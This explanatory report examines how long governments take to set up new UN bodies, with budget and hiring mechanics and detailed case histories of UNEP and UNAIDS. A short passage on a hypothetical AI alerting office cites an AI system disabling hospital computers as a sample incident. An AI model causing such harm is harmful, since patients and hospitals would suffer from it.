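# How long it takes to create a new UN body, and what speeds it up

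## What counts as creating a UN body, and how to time it

The United Nations has 193 member states and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, who work under the Secretary-General. The wider UN system includes dozens of programmes, funds, panels and agencies, and governments keep adding more. Governments have usually taken several years to get from a first official proposal to a body with people at work, though some stages have taken only weeks. Seven bodies show the range. The UN created the UN Environment Programme, UNAIDS, UN Women, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. States founded the International Renewable Energy Agency and the World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN.

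"Body" can mean many things. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, uses "international institution" broadly to cover large organizations with a founding document (such as the World Health Organization), small secretariats that serve a single treaty, and informal groups of states (such as the G7). According to the review, informal groups can often move faster because their members already agree on a good deal. They also have no permanent staff to recruit, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to create a body that needs permanent staff.

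### Who can create what

A Secretariat office is a unit of the UN's own staff under the Secretary-General, with no member states of its own. The Secretary-General can quickly merge two such units, rename one, or give existing staff a new task, but member states' powers over structure and money limit what he can do alone. Under UN80, the reform and cost-cutting drive that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in 2025, he proposes changes to the UN's structure and member states have the final say, according to Global Issues' *UN80 Initiative* (2026). A draft budget resolution of the UN General Assembly (2026) requests that he follow the agreed legislative framework and established procedures when he presents UN80 proposals. In practice he can reassign existing staff within weeks, but an office that needs new posts has to wait for governments to fund them.

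The second route is a resolution, which requires no treaty or approval from national parliaments. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, can create subsidiary bodies this way, as can the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which has 54 elected member states. The vote takes minutes, but negotiating the text beforehand takes longer because diplomats prefer one that nobody opposes.

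A resolution can also leave the staff for later. The United Nations' *PBI process* (2023), a briefing by UN budget officials, describes a 2022 draft ECOSOC resolution that strengthened the UN's expert committee on geospatial information (maps and location data) and put it in charge of the whole subject. The draft only asked the Secretary-General to identify options for a secretariat to support the committee in his next budget proposal, "within existing resources". The committee would get its new standing on the day of the vote but wouldn't know whether it had any staff until the next budget round.

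States can also create a treaty-based organization, which has its own founding treaty and whose members can differ from the UN's. Governments negotiate and sign the text, then each ratifies it at home, often through its parliament. The treaty becomes binding only when it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. The UN doesn't control how long that takes. Old treaty organizations may also be a bad guide to what is possible now. *International AI Institutions* points to strong trends that push states towards extending existing rules or adapting existing institutions, and to a shift in US policy from treaties to nonbinding agreements.

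Under any route, states can start from scratch or build on a predecessor body, an existing unit whose staff, money or mandate the new body takes over.

### How a new office gets its money

UN bodies get money from the regular budget and from voluntary contributions. All member states must pay into the regular budget, which the General Assembly approves. Regular-budget money follows a fixed procedure, while voluntary contributions from governments or others can arrive in any month.

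If governments in a General Assembly committee draft a resolution creating a Secretariat office with twenty posts, the committee can't recommend it without a cost estimate from the Secretary-General. Rule 153 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, which the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)* reproduces, requires this for any resolution that involves spending. UN staff call the estimate a statement of programme budget implications, or PBI. The 2023 briefing defines it as a supplementary budget for tasks that neither the approved budget nor the proposed one covers. To write it, budget officials go through the draft phrase by phrase and judge case by case which words oblige the Secretariat to do something new. Diplomats know this and can avoid asking for new money by using a phrase such as "within existing resources", but the new office then gets none.

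The estimate then goes to the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), a small group of budget experts elected by the Assembly. They question the Secretariat about the figures and recommend what to approve, which can be less than the Secretary-General asked for.

The Fifth Committee, the Assembly's budget committee, acts next. All member states sit on it. Under rule 153, the Assembly cannot vote on the resolution until the committee has had the chance to state the resolution's effect on the budget. The committee uses standard wording for this. For example, in the UN General Assembly's *Programme budget implications relating to the programme budget for 2025*, it decided to inform the Assembly that endorsing certain recommendations would require a further $358,500. The full Assembly, called the plenary, then approves the money alongside the resolution.

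These steps can go quickly when the sum is small. In early 2017, states had agreed how to negotiate a global compact on migration and needed funds for the talks. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, the Secretary-General issued an estimate in February of $1,244,700 for 2016–2017 and $442,000 for 2018–2019. ACABQ recommended reductions on 6 March, and the Fifth Committee took up the matter on 10 March. Governments have more reason to argue about a permanent office than about funds for a negotiation, because an office commits them to paying salaries every year.

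The budget calendar is the larger constraint. The UN's regular budget runs from January to December, and the work on it fills most of the year before. Under the schedule in a United Nations briefing (2018), the Secretariat would submit the 2022 budget in 2021, ACABQ would review the posts and other costs, another committee would review the programme plan, and the Assembly would then consider the whole. The Assembly used to budget for two years at a time, but it tried annual budgets from 2020 and made them permanent at the end of 2022, as IISD reported. A new body therefore has a main budget round every year instead of every other year.

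The budget decision tends to come in the last days of December. The Fifth Committee finished the 2023 budget on 30 December 2022. For the 2026 budget, it met for twelve weeks, from 6 October to 30 December 2025, and held 20 plenary meetings and many informal ones, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. On the closing day, the Assembly adopted one of the resulting resolutions, *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025).

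A new body that states agree on in September comes late in the budget process. The budget proposal for 2026 (United Nations, 2025) left out the cost of any decisions that governments might take later in 2025. The Fifth Committee has to consider the new body's funding as an addition, in the same weeks that it is negotiating the rest of the budget. If the body's supporters miss December, they can try again when the committee meets in the spring, but a request for permanent posts may well have to wait for the next main budget round.

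It may also come back smaller. The *Audit of implementation of the People Strategy in the Secretariat* (2025), by the UN's internal auditors (OIOS), mentions a staffing review that found one part of the organization needed about 100 more posts. Its managers requested and got 11. That was before the 2026 cuts, which eliminated 21 per cent of posts, according to Global Issues.

### From approved posts to people at work

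After a post is approved, the Secretariat still has to fill it. Its target is 120 days, but the average was 182 days in 2021, 157 in 2022 and 162 in 2023, according to the United Nations' *Overview of human resources management reform for the period 2023–2024* (2024).

Even those figures leave out part of the wait. According to *Job opening approval path*, a page of the UN's hiring manual, the count begins on the first day of the job advertisement. Before a new office can advertise, somebody must write the job descriptions and get the advertisements approved. The target in another page, *Staffing timelines*, covers the selection process, but the person selected must still leave another job and perhaps move to another country. An office that advertises on 2 January and takes 162 days will have chosen its staff by 13 June, but they are unlikely to start work before late summer. *Staffing timelines*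 also encourages field missions to save time by recruiting from rosters, which are lists of candidates who have already passed an assessment.

Some parts of the UN take much longer than average to hire. Ian Richards, an economist at the UN's trade and development body and a former staff-union leader, told Inter Press Service in March 2025 that departments like his typically need a year or more to fill a position. The Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of Staff Recruitment Policies and Practices* (2026), which covered 28 organizations, found long timelines and recurring bureaucratic bottlenecks beyond the Secretariat as well.

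The UN can run short of cash even when the Assembly has approved a budget in full, because some governments pay late or only in part. In July 2023 it suspended hiring for every vacant position on the regular budget, under rules set out in the United Nations' *Policy guideline temporary suspension of hiring* (2023). In 2025, Richards described another freeze. The internal auditors found a small case in which the Secretariat needed project managers for a programme to improve its own hiring. It got temporary funding for them for 2024 and completed the recruitment, but could not bring them in on time because it lacked the cash.

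All this is why a General Assembly vote says little about when a body will be able to do anything.

### Four dates and one measure

Comparing bodies with such different histories takes a fixed set of dates:

- **First official proposal:** a government or an official panel first formally proposes the body, in a form close to what states later create.
- **Founding decision:** states agree to create the body, by adopting a resolution or signing a treaty.
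- **Formal start:** the body comes to exist in law or in the UN's organization chart.
- **Working start:** the body has a head, staff and money, and does its main job.

Lead time is the time from the first official proposal to the working start.

The middle two dates are easy to find because they appear in published documents. They can fall on the same day if a resolution takes effect immediately, but with a treaty they may be years apart, because the formal start has to wait until the treaty enters into force. The first and last dates require judgement. People often suggest new UN bodies, and it is debatable how closely an early proposal must resemble the final body to count. Offices rarely announce the day they became useful, so researchers have to infer it from appointments, first spending and first results, and two careful people could differ by some months.

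An invented example shows how much the measured time depends on which events count as the start and the end. On 16 September 2014, a foreign minister says in a speech that the UN should do more about floods on rivers that cross borders, but she doesn't propose an institution. On 16 September 2022, an official panel proposes a UN River Office, with a director and twenty staff, to warn countries downstream. Governments negotiate for fifteen months, and the General Assembly adopts a resolution creating the office on 22 December 2023. The Secretary-General adds it to the organization chart on 29 December. The office advertises its posts in January, selects people in June, and has them arrive over the summer. It sends out its first flood warning on 16 September 2024.

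| What one counts | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding decision to formal start | 22 December 2023 | 29 December 2023 | One week |
| Founding decision to working start | 22 December 2023 | 16 September 2024 | Just under nine months |
| First official proposal to working start (lead time) | 16 September 2022 | 16 September 2024 | Two years |
| First speech to working start | 16 September 2014 | 16 September 2024 | Ten years |

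Every figure in the table is correct. The office's press officer will probably prefer to cite the week, and a critic of the UN the decade. Two years is the fairest answer for a government that already has a detailed proposal and wants to know when it could expect results. The minister's speech is of historical interest, but it didn't contain enough detail to set up an office.

Real arguments about speed depend on the same choice. *International AI Institutions* reports an objection by a critic named Roberts to copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for AI, which is that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before that panel. Those decades may well have been necessary, but they measure how long a scientific field took to mature, not how long governments took to set up a panel once one of them had proposed it.

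### What an AI alerting office would do

An AI alerting office would be a permanently staffed unit that receives reports of serious AI incidents, checks them and warns governments. For example, if an AI system disabled hospital computers in one country, that country's authorities would report it, and the office's staff would confirm the facts with the developer and other governments, then send a warning while it could still help. *International AI Institutions* lists "stabilization and emergency response" among its seven models for AI bodies, and under another model it describes a proposal by Mulgan and others for a global AI observatory with a standardized incident database. A database can be useful even if it fills slowly, but alerts require someone to be on duty when a report arrives. Covering one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even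 before allowing for leave and illness. The day after its founding decision, the office would have a name and a resolution number but no one to answer a government's call. On the River Office's timetable, that would remain true for almost nine months, so the date to plan around is when the office starts work.

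## The UN Environment Programme, 1968 to 1973

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) coordinates the UN's work on the environment from its headquarters in Nairobi, Kenya. It grew out of a conference that Sweden proposed in 1968 and hosted in 1972. Governments took four years to get from the proposal to the conference, then created UNEP within six months and had it at work within another six.

### Four years to reach a conference

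On 13 December 1967, a Swedish diplomat in the General Assembly first raised the idea of a UN conference on the environment. Sweden made a formal request on 20 May 1968, and its ambassador, Sverker Åström, argued for the conference at ECOSOC on 19 July. He spoke about soil erosion, DDT in the oceans and the possibility that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, and he suggested holding the conference in 1971.

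He did not ask for a new organization, though at least one government feared that the conference would propose one. According to the meeting's record, the UN Economic and Social Council's *Question of convening an international conference on problems of the human environment* (1968), the Belgian delegate warned that delegates without clear terms of reference might suggest "yet another international body". The British delegate doubted that a large conference would justify the time and money, and wanted a study first.

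The UN Economic and Social Council nevertheless backed the proposed conference on 30 July 1968. The General Assembly approved it on 3 December and set it for 1972. Both decisions were unanimous, according to a later Council record.

Preparations started slowly. According to *Twelve Days in Stockholm, June 1972*, a history of the conference, the Secretariat had neither the expertise nor the staff to organize it, so a young Swedish diplomat went to work there informally. A Preparatory Committee of 27 countries first met in March 1970, fifteen months after the Assembly's decision. Later that year Maurice Strong, a former energy executive who ran Canada's aid agency, became the conference's secretary-general. The committee held four two-week sessions and finished in March 1972.

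Much of this time went on persuading developing countries to take part. Brazil and others suspected that rich countries would use the environment as a reason to limit poorer countries' growth, and Swedish officials feared a boycott. Strong travelled widely to reassure governments. In June 1971, development experts meeting at Founex, in Switzerland, concluded that environmental protection and economic development could be compatible. The developing countries attended the conference, but the Soviet Union and most of its allies stayed away because of a dispute over East Germany's participation.

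### Why the decision then took only six months

The conference ran from 5 to 16 June 1972, with delegates from 113 countries. They agreed on a declaration, 109 recommendations for action, and a structure for the new body. A US summary, the National Security Archive's *United Nations Conference on the Human Environment*, lists an executive director, a governing council of 54 countries, a board to coordinate UN agencies, and a fund.

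The General Assembly therefore started from a nearly finished text. Its resolution 2997, *Institutional and financial arrangements for international environmental co-operation* (1972), repeats almost word for word the opening of the *Resolution on Institutional and Financial Arrangements* (1972) from the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment. Governments made some changes in New York, such as enlarging the council from 54 seats to 58, but kept the basic design.

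The fixed date helped because governments had to decide what they wanted before the conference in June 1972. For example, in the memo *United States International Environmental Initiative*, Kissinger and Train recommended that President Nixon propose a UN environment fund, partly because it would give the conference a chance to produce a substantive programme. The secretariat was working to the same date. According to Resources' *Stockholm the morning after*, the recommendations that delegates adopted closely followed those that UN staff had prepared over the previous year and a half.

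June was also a convenient month because the Assembly's main session runs from September to December, when it settles the budget. That left time to negotiate the details but little time for delay. The Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, adopted the draft on 2 November, and the Secretary-General's cost estimate followed on 1 December. On 15 December the Assembly adopted resolution 2997 by 116 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. It elected the 58 council members and the executive director at the same meeting.

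The conference also had a draft, a promise of money and a secretariat whose staff could carry on. The date alone can't explain UNEP's creation, since plenty of UN conferences have ended on schedule without creating anything.

### Why governments chose a small programme

UNEP needed only a resolution. The obvious alternative was a specialized agency, which is founded by treaty and works with the UN under an agreement. States signed the constitution of one such agency, the World Health Organization, in July 1946, and the treaty entered into force twenty months later, in April 1948.

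Besides being quicker to create, a small coordinating unit surely met less resistance from the existing specialized agencies than a full agency would have, and that may have been its main attraction. Several of these agencies already worked on parts of the subject and had reason to fear a competitor. The World Health Organization studied air and water pollution, for example, and UNESCO had held its own conference on the biosphere in 1968. In a US report on Stockholm released by the National Security Archive, an American official complained that the specialized agencies had fought even the proposed arrangements "every inch" of the way.

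France and West Germany were also reluctant, according to IDDRI, a French policy institute, which calls the programme an intermediate solution. For developing countries worried about their economic growth, a body that coordinated and advised was less threatening than one that might regulate.

The resulting design was light, with a "small secretariat" that Resolution 2997 made the focal point for environmental work across the UN. The agencies would keep their own programmes, and UNEP would coordinate them and use its fund to pay for new projects. The council would report to the Assembly through ECOSOC. The Assembly planned to review the whole arrangement four years later, so governments could accept parts they disliked for the time being.

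### The Environment Fund

In February 1972, four months before the Stockholm conference, Nixon proposed the fund, with a target of $100 million over five years. His advisers disagreed about the American share. Kissinger and Train wanted to offer half, while the Treasury and others wanted no more than 40 per cent. Nixon initialled the smaller figure, $40 million. The conference endorsed the fund, and the American official reporting on it thought it fair to assume that governments would pledge the full amount.

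Resolution 2997 established the Environment Fund from 1 January 1973. The regular budget would pay for the small secretariat and the council's meetings, and voluntary contributions for nearly everything else. At $100 million over five years, the Fund would bring in about $20 million a year, roughly ten times the $2.1 million the Secretary-General requested from the regular budget for 1973.

This split made the body easier to approve, because the Assembly had to vote only a small sum and governments could decide how much more to give. By June 1973 pledges had nearly reached the target, according to UNEP's *Report of the Governing Council on the work of its first session* (1973). Spending came later because the council had to approve how UNEP used the Fund, and at that first session it still had to consider the Fund's operating rules and 1973–1974 programme.

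### Strong, his staff and the move to Nairobi

The Assembly elected Strong, who had run the conference, as executive director on the same day it created UNEP, on the Secretary-General's nomination. UNEP therefore had a head from the start. He already knew the governments and had overseen the preparation of the plan he would now carry out.

Keeping the conference staff may have saved even more time. The United Nations' cost estimate, *Administrative and financial implications* (1972), proposed 34 senior and professional posts and 64 support posts. Budget officials normally cut the first-year salary estimate for new posts by 40 per cent, because recruitment takes time. For professional posts that they expected conference staff to fill, they cut it by only 5 per cent. Over a year, a 40 per cent cut implies that a post is vacant for almost five months, and a 5 per cent cut implies less than three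 weeks. These were budget assumptions, not measured hiring times, but they give a rough idea of how much hiring time UN officials expected to save by drawing on a predecessor body's staff.

The conference had not decided where the secretariat would be based. On 18 October 1972 the Secretary-General issued a report on possible locations, and developing countries pressed for a site outside Europe and North America, where the UN had its main offices. The Second Committee recommended Nairobi in November. UNEP thus became the first global institution with its headquarters in the global South, according to ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians.

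The contest over the seat did not delay everything else, mainly because governments dealt with it in a separate resolution and the staff already had offices in Geneva. The buildings in Nairobi were still under construction, so the Secretary-General proposed that the secretariat stay in Geneva for the first half of 1973 while a small unit in Nairobi prepared the move. Kenya offered free land for a future UN building, half the rent until 1978 at the latest, and a $50,000 loan towards setting up the office. The headquarters opened in October 1973.

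Moving UNEP to Nairobi in its first year must have distracted its managers somewhat, although the council had already met by then. Nairobi's lasting disadvantage was its distance from the agencies UNEP was supposed to coordinate. Most were in Europe, including the World Health Organization in Geneva, the Food and Agriculture Organization in Rome and UNESCO in Paris.

### How long it took

The Governing Council met for the first time in Geneva from 12 to 22 June 1973. By then UNEP had a head, staff and money, and the council could start directing its work, so 12 June is a reasonable working start. The founding decision and the formal start both date from 15 December 1972, because the resolution created the body without a treaty.

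The first official proposal is harder to date. Sweden's 1968 request was for a conference. UN staff and governments were discussing institutions before Stockholm, and Nixon had proposed the fund, but governments formally recommended the whole package in the conference's resolution. The last day of the conference, 16 June 1972, is therefore a cautious starting date, and counting from an earlier draft would add some months.

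| What one counts | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's formal request to the conference | 20 May 1968 | 5 June 1972 | Just over four years |
| First official proposal to founding decision | 16 June 1972 | 15 December 1972 | One day short of six months |
| Founding decision to working start | 15 December 1972 | 12 June 1973 | Just under six months |
| First official proposal to working start (lead time) | 16 June 1972 | 12 June 1973 | Just under one year |
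| Sweden's formal request to working start | 20 May 1968 | 12 June 1973 | Just over five years |

By this definition, the lead time was under a year, but a government planning a similar body shouldn't expect to match that without earlier preparation, because the Preparatory Committee had already spent two years on the negotiations that normally follow a proposal. The five-year figure, however, includes a great deal of work on pollution, development and international law that a government with a detailed plan for an office wouldn't have to repeat.

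Some of UNEP's work also took longer to begin than these dates suggest. UNEP could hold meetings and fund projects well before it could reliably warn governments of environmental harm. Many delegates at the first council wanted to prioritise Earthwatch, a programme for monitoring the environment and giving such warnings early enough for governments to act. The council established it in 1973, but the monitoring network still needed a global plan, and Strong proposed an intergovernmental meeting in 1974 to draw one up. Earthwatch later proved difficult to maintain for financial, technical and political reasons, according to *Twelve Days in Stockholm, June 1972*.

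### Did the light design leave it weak?

Almost immediately, an article in International Associations (1973) described the new body as a direct threat to other agencies' responsibilities, with no apparent solution that would avoid "the emasculation of the environmental programme". It also questioned whether an effective secretariat could back up the symbolism of basing the body in Nairobi.

Later critics called UNEP "deficient by design", arguing that governments gave it too little authority and too little secure money to lead the much larger agencies around it. The argument has some force. UNEP could not order the World Health Organization to change its programme, and most of its money was voluntary, so a donor that lost interest could give less.

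Maria Ivanova, a scholar of environmental governance, rejects the charge in *The Untold Story of the World's Leading Environment Institution* (2021). She argues that UNEP's founders deliberately made it a nimble and flexible body at the centre of the UN system, intended to establish norms and research policy while other organizations carried out the recommendations. She judges that it has delivered on much, but not all, of its mandate. Its treaty record supports her view, since its council initiated and sponsored negotiations on many environmental agreements, including the 2001 convention on persistent organic pollutants.

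Her reply is stronger on the founders' motives than on the results. A deliberate design can still leave a body without enough power for part of its job. Coordination was the part for which UNEP most needed the cooperation of agencies that had opposed it. The title of an earlier article, *UNEP in Global Environmental Governance: Design, Leadership, Location* (Ivanova, 2010), names two influences on UNEP's record besides design, leadership and location. It is hard to know how a specialized agency would have done, because governments might have spent years negotiating one and then given it no more money than UNEP received.

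### The campaign for a full agency

Some governments tried for years to get a stronger environmental body than UNEP. In 1997 Germany, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa called for a global environmental organization with UNEP as a main part of it. Environment ministers meeting in Malmö in May 2000 asked that the 2002 world summit in Johannesburg consider a much stronger institutional structure. UNEP's council then set up a group of ministers to examine weaknesses, including UNEP's finances. The summit did not create a new agency. President Jacques Chirac of France renewed the call at the General Assembly in 2003, and dozens of countries supported a French appeal in 2007.

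The campaign culminated at the UN Conference on Sustainable Development in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012. According to Linnér and Selin's *The United Nations Conference on Sustainable Development* (2013), many participants hoped for meaningful institutional change. European and African governments wanted to turn UNEP into a specialized agency, but the United States and others opposed this. The campaigners were in a weaker position than Sweden had been, because they needed governments to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and their opponents could offer to improve UNEP instead. Supporters of renewable energy had already founded their own agency outside the UN.

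The Rio conference, which closed on 22 June 2012, chose to strengthen the programme. The General Assembly put the changes into effect on 21 December, again one day short of six months later. It opened the 58-seat council to every UN member state and, in March 2013, renamed it the United Nations Environment Assembly. Governments also agreed to give UNEP more money from the UN's regular budget, but it remained a programme under the General Assembly and still depended on voluntary contributions for most of its funding.

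## UNAIDS, 1993 to 1996

UNAIDS, the Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS, coordinates the UN's work on the disease. Unlike UNEP, which had to coordinate agencies that had resisted its creation, UNAIDS belongs to the agencies it coordinates, known as its cosponsors. The original six were the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the children's fund UNICEF, the population fund UNFPA, UNESCO and the World Bank. UNAIDS began work a little over two and a half years after governments asked about a joint programme, and much of that time went into deciding how the six organizations would share it.

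### Twelve years without a joint programme

The first medical report of what became known as AIDS appeared in June 1981 (Piot, 2001). Peter Piot, the Belgian scientist who first headed UNAIDS, told the historian Harden (2009) in an interview that WHO took about five years to respond, partly because its director-general, Halfdan Mahler, thought AIDS concerned only rich countries. Mahler later admitted that he had underestimated the disease. Around 1986 Jonathan Mann, who had worked for the US public health agency, set up what became WHO's Global Programme on AIDS and began sending money and experts to African countries.

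WHO's structure made this difficult. By Piot's account, the director-general controlled only about a quarter of the organization's money and staff. Regional directors, elected by their region's health ministers, controlled the rest and disliked taking instructions from Geneva. Mann at first dealt with countries directly, but Mahler's successor, Hiroshi Nakajima, stopped this, and Mann eventually resigned.

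Piot gave several reasons why governments then looked beyond WHO. The Nordic countries in particular were unhappy with the organization under Nakajima, though less so with its AIDS programme. Uganda and Sweden argued that the epidemic threatened social and economic development and needed more than a medical response. Donors were also irritated that UN agencies spent more time fighting each other than responding to AIDS. Piot is not a neutral source, since he led UNAIDS. But Michael Merson, who succeeded Mann at WHO, had the opposite interest, and in their 2018 history of the pandemic he and Inrig describe the cosponsors as still quarrelling after UNAIDS opened.

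### From a study to a resolution

On 14 May 1993 the World Health Assembly, the meeting of WHO's member states, asked the director-general to study whether a joint and cosponsored UN programme on HIV and AIDS was feasible and to develop options for one. ECOSOC supported the request in *Resolution 1993/51* (1993).

The six agencies formed a working group, which met regularly for over a year and produced a study with three options. In January 1994, WHO's executive board chose the option of a large joint programme that would work alongside the agencies, according to ECOSOC's *Provisional Summary Record of the 21st Meeting* (1995). The plan then went to the other agencies, most of which had to consult their own governing boards. UNICEF's executive director, for example, wrote a recommendation in April (UNICEF, 1994). The boards of UNDP, UNESCO, UNFPA and UNICEF endorsed the programme, and the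 World Bank supported it.

On 26 July 1994, just over fourteen months after the World Health Assembly's request, ECOSOC endorsed the programme without a vote in resolution 1994/24, *Joint and co-sponsored United Nations programme on human immunodeficiency virus/acquired immunodeficiency syndrome* (1994). The resolution called for full implementation by January 1996 and asked for a report confirming this. It also invited the agencies to turn their working group into a formal Committee of Cosponsoring Organizations, and urged them to start at once on anything they all agreed on. It did not settle which governments would sit on the programme's board.

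### What took seventeen months

The deadline gave the agencies just over seventeen months. Their committee first met in September 1994, about two months after the resolution. A transition team with members from all six agencies spent several months on the detailed plan, and ECOSOC received its report in January 1995. Meanwhile, the committee had agreed to recommend Piot as executive director, and the Secretary-General appointed him in December 1994, between four and five months after the resolution. That left him about a year to prepare.

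Piot told Harden that the agency heads started discussing limits on UNAIDS "literally ten minutes" after they selected him. They wanted him to report to them, and he suspected they also wanted to choose his staff. He was ready to resign over either point. Richard Butler, the Australian ambassador who was leading ECOSOC's consultations on the programme, took his side and insisted that UNAIDS answer to governments. Under the final arrangement, the cosponsors and five non-governmental organizations could take part in board meetings, but only governments could vote.

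Donors disagreed about how much UNAIDS should do inside countries. Britain wanted a global centre of expertise with nothing at country level, while the United States wanted a strong secretariat whose country offices would run programmes. Under the resulting hybrid, UNAIDS would place its own advisers in some countries, and the agencies' local representatives in each country would meet as a "theme group" on AIDS.

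**Staff.** ECOSOC settled the board's membership of 22 governments only on 5 May 1995, more than nine months after the resolution. The board first met on 13 and 14 July and authorized Piot to start recruiting, which left him 171 days until the launch. In 2023, the Secretariat took an average of 162 days just to select someone for a job. The comparison is rough because WHO, not the Secretariat, handled administration for UNAIDS, but it suggests that by July it was already unrealistic to expect a full staff by the launch.

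Piot had no budget of his own at first, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for a planning retreat he held with friends at Bellagio, in Italy. In July 1995 the board asked for a two-year budget of $120 million to $140 million. It approved $120 million in mid-November, less than seven weeks before the launch.

The six agencies needed a memorandum of understanding to set out the programme's structure. They hoped to agree on it by July 1995 but didn't until October. WHO and UNAIDS signed a separate agreement on administrative services at the very end of the year. They also had to plan the handover from WHO's AIDS programme, because countries that relied on its money still needed it while UNAIDS got started.

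### The complaints of July 1995

After a year of informal consultations, ECOSOC met in Geneva on 3 July 1995 to settle the outstanding questions. The meeting lasted 65 minutes, from 12.55 p.m. to 2 p.m. The interpreters left partway through, and the delegates continued in English. They waived the rule that they should have a text for 24 hours before voting on it, and adopted the resolution by consensus.

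Several speakers were impatient. Butler conceded that the timetable had slipped and attributed the delay to the importance of the subject. Japan's delegate was pleased to see the first step taken "at long last", but warned that even well-designed machinery would fail if the agencies lacked commitment or didn't understand their role. Spain, speaking for the European Union, urged the agencies to do everything possible to finish the memorandum and insisted on the January deadline.

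Others were more concerned about control. Russia wanted WHO to keep its leading role on health and to provide the programme's administrative framework. Cuba asked what "full rights" the cosponsors would have on the board, and Butler explained that they could speak but not vote. China asked that Piot report to ECOSOC through the board. The United States thought this unnecessary but agreed in order to keep the consensus.

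No speaker opposed the programme itself, and everyone who spoke about the epidemic treated it as urgent. The chair of the agencies' committee said HIV was infecting more than 6,000 people a day. Almost all the remaining argument was about who would direct whom.

### Half the staff by April

UNAIDS became "fully operational" on 1 January 1996, according to Piot's report in ECOSOC's *Coordination Questions* (1996), though the report's staffing figures are less impressive.

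| Type of post | Approved | Filled by mid-April 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional staff at headquarters | 53 | 34 |
| Support staff at headquarters | 37 | 32 |
| Advisers in individual countries | 45 | 13 |
| Technical advisers serving several countries | 29 | 1 |
| Total | 164 | 80 |

The figure for approved headquarters posts includes some in New York, but the figure for filled ones covers only Geneva, so the total number of filled posts may have been slightly higher. Even so, about half the posts were empty three and a half months after the launch, and most of the empty ones were outside headquarters. Those vacancies were awkward because the agencies had told ECOSOC that the focus must be at country level.

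UNAIDS had chosen six more country advisers who had not yet taken up their posts, and it had brought 23 advisers to Geneva early in the year for three weeks' training. Piot expected to have appointed 30 to 32 by the end of June. Two committees recommended candidates to him, and the one for professional posts included all six cosponsors. This gave the agencies a say without letting them simply place their own people, but it probably took longer than a block transfer of staff from WHO would have.

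The theme groups, which needed no new staff, multiplied faster. There were 35 at the end of 1995 and 90 by mid-April 1996, covering 107 countries. WHO's representatives chaired 78 per cent of them, although donors had wanted to look beyond WHO. UNDP agreed only in April to handle payments and administration for UNAIDS's work in countries.

ECOSOC had wanted confirmation early in 1996 that the programme was running. In February, at Piot's request, it postponed its discussion of the report until the summer.

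### How long it took

The World Health Assembly's request of 14 May 1993 is the best candidate for the first official proposal. The Assembly asked only for a study, but it described the kind of body that governments later created. A 1992 report had suggested a new entity for AIDS in vaguer terms. *United Nations Moving Ahead On Consolidation of AIDS Programs*, a 1994 news article by Sankaran, instead credits the first proposal to WHO's executive board in January 1994. Counting from then would shorten the lead time to just under two years.

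The founding decision is resolution 1994/24. The natural date for the formal start is 1 January 1996, although the memorandum that legally establishes the programme was signed by the agency heads some time after the board's November meeting. UNAIDS had a head, an approved budget and some of its staff on 1 January, so that date can also serve as the working start. Mid-April would be a reasonable alternative if a body with half its posts empty is not yet considered to be doing its main job, and would add three and a half months.

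| What one counts | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official proposal to founding decision | 14 May 1993 | 26 July 1994 | Just over 14 months |
| Founding decision to appointment of a head | 26 July 1994 | December 1994 | Four to five months |
| Appointment of a head to first board meeting | December 1994 | 13 July 1995 | Six to seven months |
| First board meeting to working start | 13 July 1995 | 1 January 1996 | Five and a half months |
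| Founding decision to working start | 26 July 1994 | 1 January 1996 | Just over 17 months |
| First official proposal to working start (lead time) | 14 May 1993 | 1 January 1996 | Just over two years and seven months |

UNEP took about a third as long as UNAIDS to go from the founding decision to starting work. It had its head, most of its first staff and an elected council almost at once, whereas UNAIDS had to wait almost a year for a board that could approve hiring.

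### What early evaluations found

In its 1996 resolution *Report of the Joint and Co-sponsored United Nations Programme*, ECOSOC noted "with satisfaction" the progress UNAIDS had made since January. The wording is ordinary diplomatic courtesy and not much of an evaluation.

Merson and Inrig are far more critical, describing a programme that struggled to establish its leadership amid shrinking budgets, quarrelling cosponsors, inconsistent donor support and a strained relationship with WHO. UNDP, for instance, kept running its own HIV programme until early 1998, two years after the agencies were supposed to have joined forces. Merson had run the WHO programme that UNAIDS replaced, so disappointment may have affected his judgement, but the existence of UNDP's separate programme is a matter of fact.

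*HIV/AIDS* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, examined how far the UN had met its goal of leading a worldwide response. Two months later, *Update on the U.N.'s HIV/AIDS Program* (1998) reported that, according to UNAIDS officials, the UN had acted on many of the issues the office had raised. *Global Health* (2001) found that UNAIDS had improved coordination among the agencies and strengthened the global response, but that its work at country level still needed strengthening. UNAIDS had opened five years earlier with most of its country posts unfilled.

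### The plan to wind UNAIDS down

In September 2025, as part of the UN80 reforms, the Secretary-General proposed to "sunset" UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and move its expertise into other UN bodies in 2027. The programme would close in just over fifteen months, slightly less time than the agencies had needed to set it up.

UNAIDS was already shrinking under its own, slower plan. In June 2025 its board had endorsed a model that would cut secretariat staff by more than half and possibly close UNAIDS in 2030, according to Devex's *UNAIDS faces uncertain future amid UN reform push*. The plan also cut country offices from 85 to 54. Health Policy Watch's *With Future of UNAIDS in Question, Top Official Says ‘Very Difficult’* reported that the Secretary-General's proposal surprised the board. In October 2025 the board reaffirmed its own timetable, with a review by June 2027, according to UNAIDS's *Terms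 Of Reference PCB Working Group on the further transition* (2026).

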